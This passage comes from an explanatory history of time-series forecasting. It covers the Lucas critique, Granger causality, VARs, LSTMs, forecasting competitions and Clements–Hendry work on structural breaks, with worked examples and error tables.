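Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that even a real relationship may not hold after a change of policy. People act on their expectations, which depend on how the government usually behaves, so an equation that describes their past behaviour also depends on past policy.

Suppose households spend half of any extra income they expect to receive next year, and in the past 80 percent of any change in income has lasted into the following year. A household that receives an extra £1,000 this year expects another £800 next year and spends £400. A regression of spending on this year's income gives a coefficient of 0.4. The government then announces a one-off rebate of £1,000. The regression predicts £400 of extra spending, but households expect no rebate next year, so they spend nothing extra. To predict the rebate's effect correctly, an economist would have to estimate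 the 0.5 and the 0.8 separately and work out how the policy changes the 0.8.

Lag-based models have the same weakness. Their coefficients combine those of the underlying causal system, as Zellner and Palm had shown, so they also change when behaviour does.

In Cooper's tests, almost all the equations for the demand side of the economy, except those for inventories, changed significantly between the estimation and forecast periods. But Cooper found no clear connection between an equation's stability and the accuracy of its forecasts. Meese and Rogoff suspected that oil shocks and new policies had changed the coefficients of their models, but noted that this would not by itself explain why persistence did better. Changing coefficients probably account for some of the causal models' errors, but how much is unclear.

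### How accurate a driver forecast has to be

Outside such tests, a forecaster rarely knows the driver's later values and has to forecast them too. In 1983 Richard Ashley proposed a criterion for deciding whether a driver forecast is accurate enough to use. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) calls this criterion Ashley's index.

Suppose y = βx + e, where x is the driver, and the forecast of x has error variance V. Using that forecast to predict y gives an error variance of β²V + var e, while leaving x out and predicting the mean of y gives β²·var x + var e. The driver forecast therefore helps only if V is smaller than var x. If V is larger, including the driver makes the forecast of y worse than leaving it out, even though the driver is a real cause and β is exactly right.

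The requirement is stricter when the alternative is a good lag-based forecast, because the lags already contain some information about the driver. In the hidden-driver example, the Kalman filter's mean squared error one step ahead is 0.714, and 0.25 of that is noise that no driver forecast can remove. A driver forecast used in place of the lags therefore does better only if V is below 0.714 − 0.25 = 0.464, which is less than half the driver's variance of 1. The next table gives this limit at other horizons and compares it with the error from measuring the driver exactly today and extrapolating.

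| Steps ahead | A driver forecast beats lags if its error variance is below | Error variance from extrapolating today's driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.657 | 0.590 |
| 3 | 0.780 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.910 | 0.893 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.988 |

The limit is looser at long horizons, but driver forecasts also get worse.

A forecaster can also average the driver forecast and the lag-based estimate of x. If their errors are independent and V is exactly 0.464, this halves the error variance in x to 0.232 and lowers the error variance in y from 0.714 to 0.482. In practice, many of the same surprises will cause errors in both, so the improvement will usually be smaller.

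Ashley's condition explains why causal models can disappoint in everyday use, but it can't explain the results of Cooper or of Meese and Rogoff, because they set V to zero.

### The causal modellers' replies

Goldfeld's main objection to Cooper's test was that it covered only one quarter ahead, while forecasters usually need to predict further ahead. He compared a two-lag autoregression for real GNP with the Office of Business Economics (OBE) model, one of Cooper's seven. The figures are average absolute errors in billions of dollars for 1955 to 1966.

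| Quarters ahead | Autoregression | OBE model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 6.93 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 9.55 | 4.47 |
| 4 | 11.39 | 4.92 |
| 5 | 13.17 | 5.42 |
| 6 | 14.43 | 5.82 |

The autoregression's error quadruples over six quarters, while the causal model's grows by a factor of 2.5. But these figures come from simulations of past years, and Goldfeld himself warned that such tests overstate the accuracy of models whose drivers are hard to forecast. As in the hidden-driver example, the overstatement is largest at long horizons.

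A second reply was that nobody used the models as mechanically as Cooper did. Professional forecasters adjusted the constants in their equations when they knew of a strike or saw that recent forecasts had been too low. Goldfeld cites a study by Evans, Haitovsky and Treyz in which real forecasts, made with such adjustments and guessed values for the drivers, were often more accurate than mechanical runs of the same models with the true values. *Comparisons of Macroeconomic Forecasts* also reports that the forecasters' original adjustments worked better than other methods of setting the constants.

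These results show that the forecasters had useful knowledge, but they don't show how much the causal equations contributed. Raising an equation's constant because last quarter's forecast was too low also uses the series' own past, so part of the success of adjusted forecasts is evidence that past values help predict the series.

The third reply was that causal models serve a purpose other than forecasting. A finance minister wants to know what a tax cut would do, and a model that contains only past values of GNP can't answer that because it doesn't include a tax rate. Forecasting contests are also a poor guide to which model answers such questions best. In the earlier example with autocorrelated errors, the regression on the driver alone produced the worst forecasts but had exactly the right coefficient. Lucas agreed that success in short-term forecasting is little evidence of usefulness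 for policy, but he thought the existing causal models were suited only to forecasting, in which case the minister could not rely on them either.

### Granger causality

Both sides needed a way to test whether a covariate improves a forecast made from a series' own past, and Clive Granger had proposed one in 1969. A variable x "Granger-causes" y if past values of x improve the forecast of y beyond what past values of y, and any other information in the model, already provide. The test compares the errors of a model that uses only lags of y with those of a model that adds lags of x.

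Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, argued that the two models should be compared mainly on data that neither was fitted to. They applied this approach to total advertising and total consumer spending. They could not reject the hypothesis that advertising does not cause consumption, but found some evidence that consumption causes advertising. *Causality among sales, advertising and prices* notes that firms may set their advertising budgets as a percentage of sales, which could explain this direction. Advertising could still work well for individual brands, since a campaign can take customers from a competitor without raising total spending.

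The name "Granger causality" is misleading because the test only checks whether one series helps predict another. Suppose the weather is the hidden driver of electricity use, y. Past readings from an accurate thermometer improve the one-step forecast, so they Granger-cause electricity use, even though breaking the thermometer would not change how much electricity people use.

A real cause can also fail the test. If the driver had no persistence, it would still account for 80 percent of the variance of y, but it would fail the test because its past values would be useless for forecasting. Advertising that raises spending only within the same quarter could easily go undetected for this reason.

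### Vector autoregressions as a compromise

In 1980 Christopher Sims argued that the large causal models depended on many assumptions that nobody really believed. For example, to separate supply from demand, an economist might assume that the weather in Brazil affects the supply of coffee but not the demand. But buyers who hear of a frost will stock up before the price rises, so the weather affects demand too.

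Sims proposed the vector autoregression, or VAR, which regresses each variable on past values of itself and of all the others. With two variables and one lag, it is

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·x(t−1) + shock

x(t) = c·y(t−1) + d·x(t−1) + shock

Cooley and LeRoy explain in *Atheoretical macroeconometrics* that prior information guides only the choice of variables and the number of lags in a vector autoregression. If b, the coefficient on past values of x in the equation for y, is zero, x does not Granger-cause y.

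A VAR uses outside information without requiring a separate forecast of any driver, because it forecasts all its variables together. In Howrey's example of a firm, a VAR of output and orders would forecast next month's output with an error variance of 1, compared with 1.5 for a forecast from past output alone, even if the forecaster had no data on public spending. But a VAR uses only past values of its variables, so in the step example it would miss the first value at 110, as an autoregression does, unless another variable in the system had moved beforehand.

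The main practical difficulty with a vector autoregression (VAR) is the number of coefficients, which grows with the square of the number of variables. The VAR that Meese and Rogoff tested was also less accurate than persistence. For the yen, their six-variable VAR used four lags, so each equation had 24 lag coefficients, estimated from only 45 months of data for the first forecasts. As a remedy, Robert Litterman had already suggested starting each equation from a random walk, which gives the persistence forecast, and moving away from it only where the data clearly support something else.

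### Exchange rate forecasts since 1983

Economists have tried to overturn Meese and Rogoff's result ever since. Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 published forecast errors and divided each by the error of a random walk. The ratios averaged 1.042, so the models' errors were on average about 4 percent larger than the random walk's. Journals probably prefer to publish successful forecasts, so the true average is probably somewhat higher. Jackson and Magkonis found almost no sign that results were better for more recent periods.

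Models based on purchasing power parity, the idea that exchange rates move towards the level at which goods cost the same in both countries, had errors about 7 percent lower than those of standard monetary models. Errors relative to persistence also fell as the horizon lengthened, by roughly 5 percent for every two years. More complex models did worse than simple linear ones, by about 5 percent for nonlinear models and about 6 percent for a group that included VARs. Jackson and Magkonis conclude that linear models based on purchasing power parity can beat a random walk. These models rely heavily on the series' own current value, because they forecast that an unusually high or low exchange rate will gradually return to normal.

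The currencies of countries that export a lot of raw materials are a partial exception. Yu-chin Chen and Rogoff reported in 2003 that the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars tend to move with the world prices of those countries' exports, including in data not used to fit the models. World commodity prices are much closer to true drivers than interest rates are, because a small economy has little influence on them, but an Australian forecaster still has to predict them.

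## 1990 to 2020: Recurrent networks and LSTMs

In every method described so far, the forecaster has to choose the form of the forecasting equation before estimating its coefficients. Neural networks learn much of that form from the data. A network consists of many simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually passes it through a curved function. With enough units, a network can approximate almost any relationship, so the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance whether demand follows a straight line or a curve as it rises in colder weather.

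An ordinary network treats each set of inputs separately and keeps nothing from one step to the next. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described a simple way to add a memory. The network has a layer of hidden units between its inputs and its output. After each step it copies their values and uses them as extra inputs at the next step, so they serve as its state. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, write the update in this form:

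h(t) = S(W·h(t−1) + V·input(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the state, a list of numbers, and W, V and b are weights that training adjusts. S is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A final layer turns the state into a forecast.

Now reduce the network to one unit, leave out the curve and the constant, and use the series itself as the input:

h(t) = w·h(t−1) + c·y(t)

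With w = 0.7 and c = 0.3, this is simple exponential smoothing with a = 0.3. With w = 0.28 and c = 0.52, it is the steady Kalman filter's forecast for the hidden-driver example, and training on a long enough series would produce roughly those weights. If the shocks are normally distributed, even a very large network can't get below the filter's mean squared error of 0.714.

Elman, a cognitive scientist interested in language, trained the networks to predict the next item in a sequence. In one experiment the consonants b, d and g came in random order, but one "a" always followed b, two "i"s followed d and three "u"s followed g. On a new sequence built by the same rules, the trained network made small errors on the vowels and large ones on the consonants. It could predict that a consonant was due, but not which one. As with the peas that hit Yule's pendulum, past values help predict the effects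 of the last consonant but not which one comes next.

### How far back a network can learn

Training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the forecast error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. To find the influence of an input from 24 steps ago, the calculation multiplies 24 factors, one for each step. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, explain why this often fails. Each factor is a weight times the slope of the sigmoid curve, which is never more than 0.25. With a weight of 1, the product over seven steps is at most 1/16,384, and over 24 steps it is effectively zero. Training then hardly responds to the value at the same hour yesterday, even in data like the heat demand series, where the correlation at that lag is 0.97. (With factors above 1, the product explodes instead and training becomes unstable.) One way around the problem is to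 supply y(t−24) directly as an input.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own solution was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Its basic part is a cell that carries its content forward with a weight of exactly 1, so the factor is 1 at every step. At each step the network also computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much enters and leaves the cell. On artificial tasks the network learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

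This cell could add to its content but had no way to discard it. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that with a continuous stream of data the content could grow without limit until the network broke down. They added a forget gate, which most LSTMs now have:

f(t) = S(Wf·h(t−1) + Vf·input(t) + bf)

n(t) = tanh(Wn·h(t−1) + Vn·input(t) + bn)

C(t) = f(t)·C(t−1) + i(t)·n(t)

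h(t) = o(t)·tanh(C(t))

C is the cell's content, n is the new content that could be added to it, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The input gate i(t) and the output gate o(t) have the same formula as the forget gate f(t), each with its own weights.

If the forget gate stays at 0.7, the cell's content halves in about 2 steps, since 0.7² = 0.49. Halving takes about 69 steps at 0.99 and about 690 at 0.999. The training signal travelling back through the cell fades at the same rate. Exponential smoothing has a fixed decay rate, but an LSTM's can change with the data.

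### One step of an LSTM

The step example shows how this works. Let the input be (y − 100)/10, so that it is 0 before the factory opens and 1 afterwards. To keep the arithmetic short, the network has one cell, and its gates don't depend on h(t−1). The chosen weights are:

i = S(−0.85 + 2·input), f = S(0.85 − 2·input), n = tanh(input), o = 0.95, forecast = 100 + 16.4·h

With these weights, the forget gate f always equals 1 − i, where i is the input gate. While the series stays at 100, the input gate is 0.30 and the forget gate is 0.70, which is similar to smoothing with a = 0.3. When the first value of 110 arrives, the input gate rises to 0.76 and the forget gate falls to 0.24. The new content is tanh(1) = 0.76, so the cell's content becomes 0.24 × 0 + 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58. The state is 0.95 × tanh(0.58) = 0.495, and the next forecast is 108.1. The one after that is 109.6. Simple smoothing with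 a = 0.3 gives 103 and 105.1 for the same two steps.

With the same weights, if the series fell to 90 instead, the input gate would drop to 0.05 and the next forecast would be 99.4, as if the fall were noise. Training could produce such weights if rises in past data had usually lasted and falls had not. When the series is its only input, the network is therefore a nonlinear autoregression. It forecasts from past values, but the weight on each one can depend on the values themselves.

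Tanh never exceeds 1, which also means this network's forecast can't exceed 111.9. If a second factory took the series to 150, the forecast would stay near 112 indefinitely. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, show a similar failure in which machine learning models trained on the raw values of a rising series could hardly forecast beyond the range of their training data. Training on the changes between successive values, as ARIMA models do, largely avoids this.

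### What the state contains depends on the inputs

Nothing in these equations ties the state to the series that the forecaster wants to predict. The state summarizes the history of whatever inputs the forecaster supplies. Take the unit

h(t) = 0.5·h(t−1) + 0.5·input(t)

This is exponential smoothing when the input is electricity demand, and the British grid operator's effective temperature, which describes the delayed response of buildings to the weather, when the input is air temperature. The table shows the results of both versions for the earlier cold spell, in which the temperature falls by 10 °C overnight and stays there. The temperature versions convert each degree of effective temperature into 562 MW.

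| Day of the cold spell | Error (MW), input is demand up to yesterday | Error (MW), input is temperature up to yesterday | Error (MW), input includes a correct temperature forecast for today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,810 | 2,810 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,810 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,110 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,410 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the forecaster assumes that today will be as cold as yesterday. This is true from the second day, and the unit already responds correctly to the cold. A larger network with only demand as its input could also recover by the second day, because each day's rise in demand is half the previous day's, so the last two days' demand is enough to calculate the next. Noise in the demand data would make this much less reliable. No network can avoid the first day's error without a weather forecast.

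When the inputs include both the series and a driver, training weights them to minimize forecast error. Suppose that in the hidden-driver example the forecaster has a measurement of the driver with an error variance of 1, while the series measures the same driver with an error variance of 0.25. The best forecast weights each reading in inverse proportion to its error variance, so the latest value of the series gets four times the weight of the latest driver measurement, even though only the driver affects the future. If the driver measurement were exact, the series would get no weight. A small weight on temperature in a trained network may therefore reflect a badly placed thermometer rather than a weak effect of temperature.

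A forecaster who wants the network to learn how a series responds to an outside cause can leave the series' own past values out of the inputs, as hydrologists usually do when they train LSTMs to predict river flow from rainfall. Those past values would partly capture the effects of persistent causes that nobody has measured, so the network loses that information.

### Networks that learn to repeat the last value

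Training usually minimizes the one-step-ahead error. On a strongly autocorrelated series, copying the last value is nearly as accurate as any forecast from past values can be. The table shows this for AR(1) series with different lag-1 autocorrelations.

| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance explained by persistence | Variance explained by the best forecast from past values | Reduction in mean squared error relative to persistence |
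|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60% | 64% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 90.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 98.01% | 0.5% |

When a daily series has an autocorrelation of 0.99, a network that explains 98 percent of the variance may have learned only to repeat its latest input. Knowing in advance a driver that accounts for half the variance of each day's shock would halve the mean squared error but raise the share of variance explained only from 98 to 99 percent.

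The problem is even harder to see on a plot. Hewamalage and colleagues point out in their guide to evaluation that a persistence forecast updated at every step is the series itself, shifted one step to the right. On a plot that shows 500 steps across 25 centimetres, the shift is half a millimetre. Readers notice this small horizontal gap between the lines, but the error is the vertical gap, which is large wherever the series moves quickly. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest plotting forecasts against actual values without the time axis, and using error measures to choose between models.

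The simplest check is to divide the network's error by that of persistence on the same test data. For a seasonal series, the baseline should be the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as the same hour yesterday. A ratio close to 1 means the network has added little, though the network may not be at fault. If the series is a random walk, persistence is the best possible forecast, and any apparent improvement is due to chance and would disappear in a large enough test.

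Scoring changes instead of levels also helps. The forecaster subtracts the last known value from both the forecast and the outcome, then measures how much of the variance in actual changes the predicted changes explain. Persistence always predicts a change of zero, so it explains none of it. In the example with an autocorrelation of 0.99, the best forecast from past values explains 0.5 percent of this variance, and the one that also uses the driver explains about 50 percent. On levels, the same two forecasts score 98 and 99 percent.

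A forecaster can test how much an input contributes to the network's accuracy by retraining the network without it. If removing temperature leaves the error unchanged, temperature added no information beyond what the lags provided. Temperature may still affect demand, because the two inputs can partly replace each other. The test is most informative on days when the weather changes suddenly, because the lags are then a poor substitute for temperature.

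Some forecasts also look too good because information from the future has leaked into the inputs. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it into training and test data. For example, a centred three-day average contains tomorrow's value, so a network that also has today's and yesterday's values can recover tomorrow's exactly by multiplying the average by three and subtracting the other two. Hewamalage and colleagues also describe a more ordinary mistake, in which a "day-ahead" model uses the current day's totals, which aren't available until midnight.

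### The networks that lost to exponential smoothing

The best-known test of neural networks against older forecasting methods began with doubts about a 2017 article. It reported very accurate neural network forecasts of share prices, which are close to random walks. Spyros Makridakis, who organizes forecasting competitions, and two colleagues asked for the details needed to repeat the work and got no answer. They then ran their own comparison and published it in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018).

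They took 1,045 monthly series, mostly from business and economics, from an earlier competition called M3. Each series had between 81 and 126 values, and they kept the last 18 for testing. No method used outside variables. The table gives symmetric percentage errors for forecasts one month ahead, which divide each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. The last column gives a normalized squared error on the data used to fit the model.

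| Method | Error one month ahead (%) | Error on past data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, form chosen automatically | 7.12 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA, form chosen automatically | 7.19 | 2.59 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 7.25 | 2.38 |
| Ordinary neural network | 8.39 | 2.11 |
| Persistence, adjusted for season | 8.58 | 3.66 |
| Recurrent network | 9.48 | 1.98 |
| LSTM | 11.67 | 1.84 |

The LSTM fitted the training data best of all the methods in the table but forecast worst, a clear sign of overfitting, in which a model learns noise as if it were a pattern. The recurrent network did better on a second error measure, which put it slightly ahead of persistence but still behind ARIMA and every form of smoothing.

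The set-up made this outcome likely. Makridakis and colleagues trained a separate network on each series. Their LSTM, with three inputs and six cells, had at least 200 weights to estimate from about 60 to 110 monthly values, while simple smoothing has one. The recurrent network also used only linear functions, so it could represent only the linear relationships that ARIMA models already cover. The results show that small networks are a poor choice for a single short series, though Makridakis and colleagues noted that longer series might give a different result.

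### Training one network on many series

A year earlier, *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), a paper from Amazon, had proposed a way around the shortage of data. A large retailer has a short sales history for each product but a very large number of products. The paper's model, also called DeepAR, is a single LSTM that learns its weights from all the series together but keeps a separate state for each. The network can therefore learn from thousands of older products how sales usually develop, and apply this to a product with almost no history.

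At each step, the network takes the previous value of the series, the covariates for the current step and its own previous state as inputs. It outputs a probability distribution for the current value, described for example by a mean and a standard deviation. Because some products sell thousands of times more than others, the program divides each series by its average before the network processes it, then multiplies the output by that average.

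After the first step of a forecast, DeepAR needs the previous value of the series as an input, but that value hasn't been observed yet. It therefore draws a random value from its own predicted distribution, uses that as the next input, and repeats this to the end of the forecast period. Many such runs give a range of possible futures. Covariates such as prices or promotions can also enter at every step, but their future values must be known in advance or forecast.

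Salinas and colleagues report about 15 percent better accuracy than the best earlier methods. Their experiments used simple covariates, such as the age of the series and the day of the week, so the improvement mostly reflects learning from many series and does not show how much prices or promotions would add.

### Errors that build up when forecasts become inputs

Using forecasts as inputs can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a network has learned to multiply the last value by 1.01 when the correct factor is 1. Its forecast one month ahead is 1 percent too high, which is hard to notice. Its forecast 18 months ahead is about 20 percent too high (1.01^18 ≈ 1.20). Training to minimize one-step errors does little to prevent this, because the network receives only real values during training, never its own forecasts.

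A network can also be trained to forecast every horizon directly, instead of feeding each forecast back in to produce the next. Makridakis and colleagues compared the two approaches for the ordinary neural network over 18 months. Feeding forecasts back gave an average error of 12.3 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for a separate network for each horizon and 13.5 percent for one network with 18 outputs. With such short series, learning 18 relationships instead of one seems to have done more harm than accumulated errors did. Salinas and colleagues also saw no ill effects from the mismatch between training and forecasting, and a training method designed to reduce it did not noticeably improve accuracy. Feeding forecasts back can add error in principle, but these two studies suggest that it isn't always the main source of error.

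Known-future covariates limit the damage because they supply correct information at every step. A forecast fed back into the network adds no information beyond what was available at the start.

### The hybrid that won the M4 competition

Makridakis's next competition, M4, took place in 2018 with 100,000 series and again no outside variables. The winner was Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, whose method combined exponential smoothing with an LSTM. For each series, equations similar to Holt-Winters track the level and the seasonal factors, using smoothing weights fitted to that series alone. The method divides recent values by both, and an LSTM that many series share forecasts what remains:

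forecast = LSTM output × level × seasonal factor

The final forecast averages the results of several such networks. Its error was nearly 10 percent lower than the competition benchmark's, which was the average of three smoothing methods. None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat that benchmark.

Dividing by the level avoids the ceiling in the one-cell LSTM above, because a series at 110 gives the network the same inputs as one 100 times larger. It also lets the network learn from many series what usually follows a jump. In the step example with a = 0.3, the level is 103 after the first value of 110, so the network's input is 110/103, or about 1.07. If such jumps have usually lasted in other series, the LSTM can output the same ratio, and multiplying it by the level gives a next forecast of 110. The network still cannot predict the jump itself.

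The design of the M4 competition may have helped the shared network. The series did not all cover the same dates, and as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir note, one series can then contain information about another's future. If a recession appears in the training data of a thousand series, a network could learn its shape and apply it to a series that ends just before the recession. Smoothing models fitted separately to each series could not have benefited in this way, but nobody has shown that this explains Smyl's result.

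Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara tested recurrent networks without Smyl's additions against automatic smoothing and ARIMA on several public collections of series. They found the networks competitive in many cases but "no silver bullets". The networks could learn seasonal patterns directly when the series in a collection had similar ones. Otherwise, removing the seasonal patterns first worked better.

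### Comparisons that mix different inputs

Since 2020, forecasters have increasingly trained one network on many series, and much of the research has moved from LSTMs to transformers. A transformer gives each past value a weight computed from the data instead of passing a state from step to step, as an LSTM does. More recently, forecasters have begun using networks already trained on very large collections of series, which can forecast a new series without further training. New designs appear constantly, and the papers introducing them usually report better results than earlier designs.

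Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, first posted in December 2025, argue that differences in accuracy in such tables are often attributed to the wrong cause. One of their main examples is covariates. In their original versions, the transformer iTransformer uses calendar information, such as the time of day, but the transformers PatchTST and Crossformer and the linear model DLinear do not. Moretti and colleagues tested all four models with and without this information. The table gives mean squared errors, on rescaled data, for forecasts covering the next 96 steps. The solar data are ten-minute output from 137 plants, and the traffic data are hourly road occupancy at 862 sensors.

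| Model | Solar, without calendar | Solar, with calendar | Traffic, without calendar | Traffic, with calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.225 | 0.196 | 0.383 | 0.355 |
| iTransformer | 0.221 | 0.197 | 0.444 | 0.409 |
| Crossformer | 0.177 | 0.176 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| DLinear | 0.285 | 0.246 | 0.648 | 0.609 |

In their original versions, iTransformer appears 12 percent better than PatchTST on the solar data (0.197 against 0.225). That advantage comes entirely from the time data that only iTransformer receives, and the two perform almost equally when given the same inputs.

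The clock probably helps so much here because the models received only the last 96 values. For the solar data that is 16 hours, so for the first half of the forecast period the window doesn't include the same time a day earlier. The traffic window covers four days, so for the first three days of the forecast it doesn't include the same hour a week earlier. A longer history might therefore replace part of what the calendar provides. Crossformer gained almost nothing from the calendar on either dataset, so the benefit also depends on the model.

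Moretti and colleagues also compared designs with standardized inputs, including a recurrent network with gates similar to an LSTM's. Its errors were within 2 percent of PatchTST's on weather and solar data, but 13 percent higher on traffic and 18 percent higher on electricity use. On electricity use, even a separate linear regression for each customer did better than the recurrent network. The choice of design clearly still matters on some data, but adding the calendar as an input changed errors by up to 14 percent, about as much as many of the differences between designs. Moretti and colleagues propose that every new model come with a short form listing its covariates, its preprocessing and which of its weights the series share.

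## 1998 to 2021: What happens when an outside cause shifts suddenly

Knowing the time of day helps a network forecast traffic only while traffic follows its usual daily pattern. In two books first published in 1998 and 1999, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry examined what happens to forecasts when such patterns change. Forecasting theory had usually assumed that the model was correct and that the economy would keep working as before. Castle and Hendry explain in *Modelling our Changing World* (2019) that, under those assumptions, a model containing the true causes forecasts better than one without them.

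The first book, *Forecasting Economic Time Series*, shows that many such results fail without these assumptions. The second, *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series* (2001 edition), traces most systematic forecast failure to shifts in the fixed parts of a model, such as the constant terms that help set the average to which its forecasts return.

### Why a shift in the average does most damage

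Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, demonstrate the problem with artificial data from the equation

y(t) = c + φ·y(t−1) + x(t) + ε(t)

Here x is a driver whose future values the forecaster knows, φ is 0.8, and x and ε each have variance 1. After 40 steps, Hendry and Mizon cut φ to 0.4 for five steps and then restore it. If c is 0 and the driver averages zero, the forecasts get only slightly worse, even when the forecaster leaves the driver out. If c is 10, the same change in φ makes them far worse.

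When the driver averages zero, the long-run average of y is c/(1 − φ). If c = 0, the average is zero before and after the change, but if c = 10, it falls from 50 to 16.7. The table uses c = 10 and leaves out the random terms.

| Step after the change | Actual value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 50.0 | −20.0 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 34.0 | −12.0 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 27.6 | −8.8 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 25.0 | −7.5 |
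| 5 | 17.0 | 24.0 | −7.0 |

Even the last of these errors is seven times the standard deviation of the shocks. From the second step on, each forecast is higher than the latest observed value, although the series is falling, because the model pulls its forecasts back towards 50. Castle and Hendry show the same pattern in real data. In their plot of two-year forecasts of American output around 2008, successive forecasts point upwards while output falls.

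Knowing the driver doesn't help here. Hendry and Mizon found almost the same failure with c = 0 and a driver averaging 10, although the model was correct until φ changed. In another experiment, the driver again averaged 10, but c jumped from 10 to 50 as φ fell. This kept the long-run average at 100, since (10 + 10)/0.2 = (50 + 10)/0.6, and even a model without the driver showed no obvious failure.

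*An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry and Mizon, 2011) splits the one-step forecast error of a model that omits a driver into eleven parts. The next table covers all but two small interaction terms and gives sizes for an AR(1) series with φ = 0.8 and shocks of variance 1.

| Source of error | Average error | Addition to mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| New random shock | 0 | 1.00 |
| Estimating the average and φ from 50 observations | about 0 | 0.04 |
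| Using 0.6 for φ because the model has the wrong form | 0 | 0.11 |
| φ falls to 0.4 but the average stays the same | 0 | 0.44 at first |
| Omitting a random driver with variance 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Model's average is 1 too low from the start | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Latest value recorded 1 too low | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Long-run average rises by 10 | 2.0 | 4.00 |

Omitting an outside cause makes forecasts less accurate, but it also worsens the model's fit to past data, so the forecaster already expects errors of about that size. A level shift, however, adds an error of the same sign to every forecast, and the forecaster cannot foresee it from the model's past performance.

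### Differencing as protection

The AR(1) model in the step example stayed 2 too low for the same reason. Such a model forecasts m + φ·(y(t−1) − m), where m is the old average. Suppose a driver raises the average by d, so that the series now follows

y(t) = m + d + φ·(y(t−1) − m − d) + ε(t)

Subtracting the forecast from the actual value leaves an error of (1 − φ)·d + ε(t). The first term is the same at every step, so the forecasts stay off by that amount on average until someone re-estimates the model. With φ = 0.8 and d = 10, the first term is 2.

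One of Clements and Hendry's remedies is to difference the model after estimating it. The forecaster keeps φ but applies it to the latest change instead of the distance from the average:

forecast of y(t) = y(t−1) + φ·(y(t−1) − y(t−2))

The old average m no longer appears. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, point out that differencing is equivalent to adding the original model's latest error to its next forecast, so the new error is the original model's current error minus its previous one. From the second step after the shift, both errors contain (1 − φ)·d, which cancels and leaves ε(t) − ε(t−1). That difference averages zero but has twice the variance of ε(t). Differencing therefore helps from the second step on if (1 − φ)·d is larger than the standard deviation of the shocks.

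The table compares mean squared errors one step ahead for φ = 0.8, d = 10 and shocks of variance 1.

| Time of forecast | Original model | Differenced model | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| 1st step after it | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.11 |
| 2nd step | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| 3rd step | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 5th step | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| 10th step | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.18 |

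Castle and colleagues compare this protection to insurance. Suppose the forecaster would need 12 steps to notice the shift and re-estimate the original model. The differenced model's squared error is 1 unit higher than the original model's at the first of those steps and 3 units lower at each of the other eleven, a net reduction of 32 units. At every calm step its squared error is 1 unit higher, so it reduces total error only if shifts this large come more often than once in 32 calm steps.

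In this example, persistence protects against shifts with much less loss of accuracy in calm periods. It adds 0.11 to the squared error at each calm step and saves about 36 units after a shift, so it would reduce total error even if shifts came only once in 300 calm steps. This may partly explain why persistence did so well against causal models of exchange rates. However, the added error is this small only because autocorrelation is high. With φ = 0.3, the mean squared error of persistence in calm periods would be 1.54.

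A differenced model can also overshoot. The calculation above assumes that the series approaches its new average gradually, but in the step example it jumps to 110 at once. The model then forecasts 110 + 0.8 × 10 = 118 for the next value, and its forecasts are exact only after that. Castle and Hendry warn against choosing a model for policy just because it forecasts well after a shift.

### British output and unemployment after 2008

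Castle and colleagues tested these remedies on British data from the financial crisis. They forecast annual GDP growth one quarter ahead from the start of 2008 to mid-2011, and unemployment one year ahead from 2009 to 2014. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points. The corrected versions use differencing or add the latest error.

| Series and inputs | Original model | Corrected model | Persistence |
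|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth: own lags | 1.65 | 0.98 | 1.61 |
| GDP growth: own lags, inflation and interest rate | 2.04 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Unemployment: own lags and the real interest rate minus real growth | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

For GDP growth, the correction reduced the error by more than 40 percent in both models, while data on inflation and interest rates made the forecasts worse. Unemployment rose only from 5.5 to 8 percent after output fell by 6 percent, and because unemployment had no clear level shift, the correction mostly added noise to its forecasts. Six yearly forecasts are a very small sample, but Castle and colleagues also looked at 1944 to 1949 and 1975 to 1980, when unemployment did shift, and methods that adapt quickly did best in both periods.

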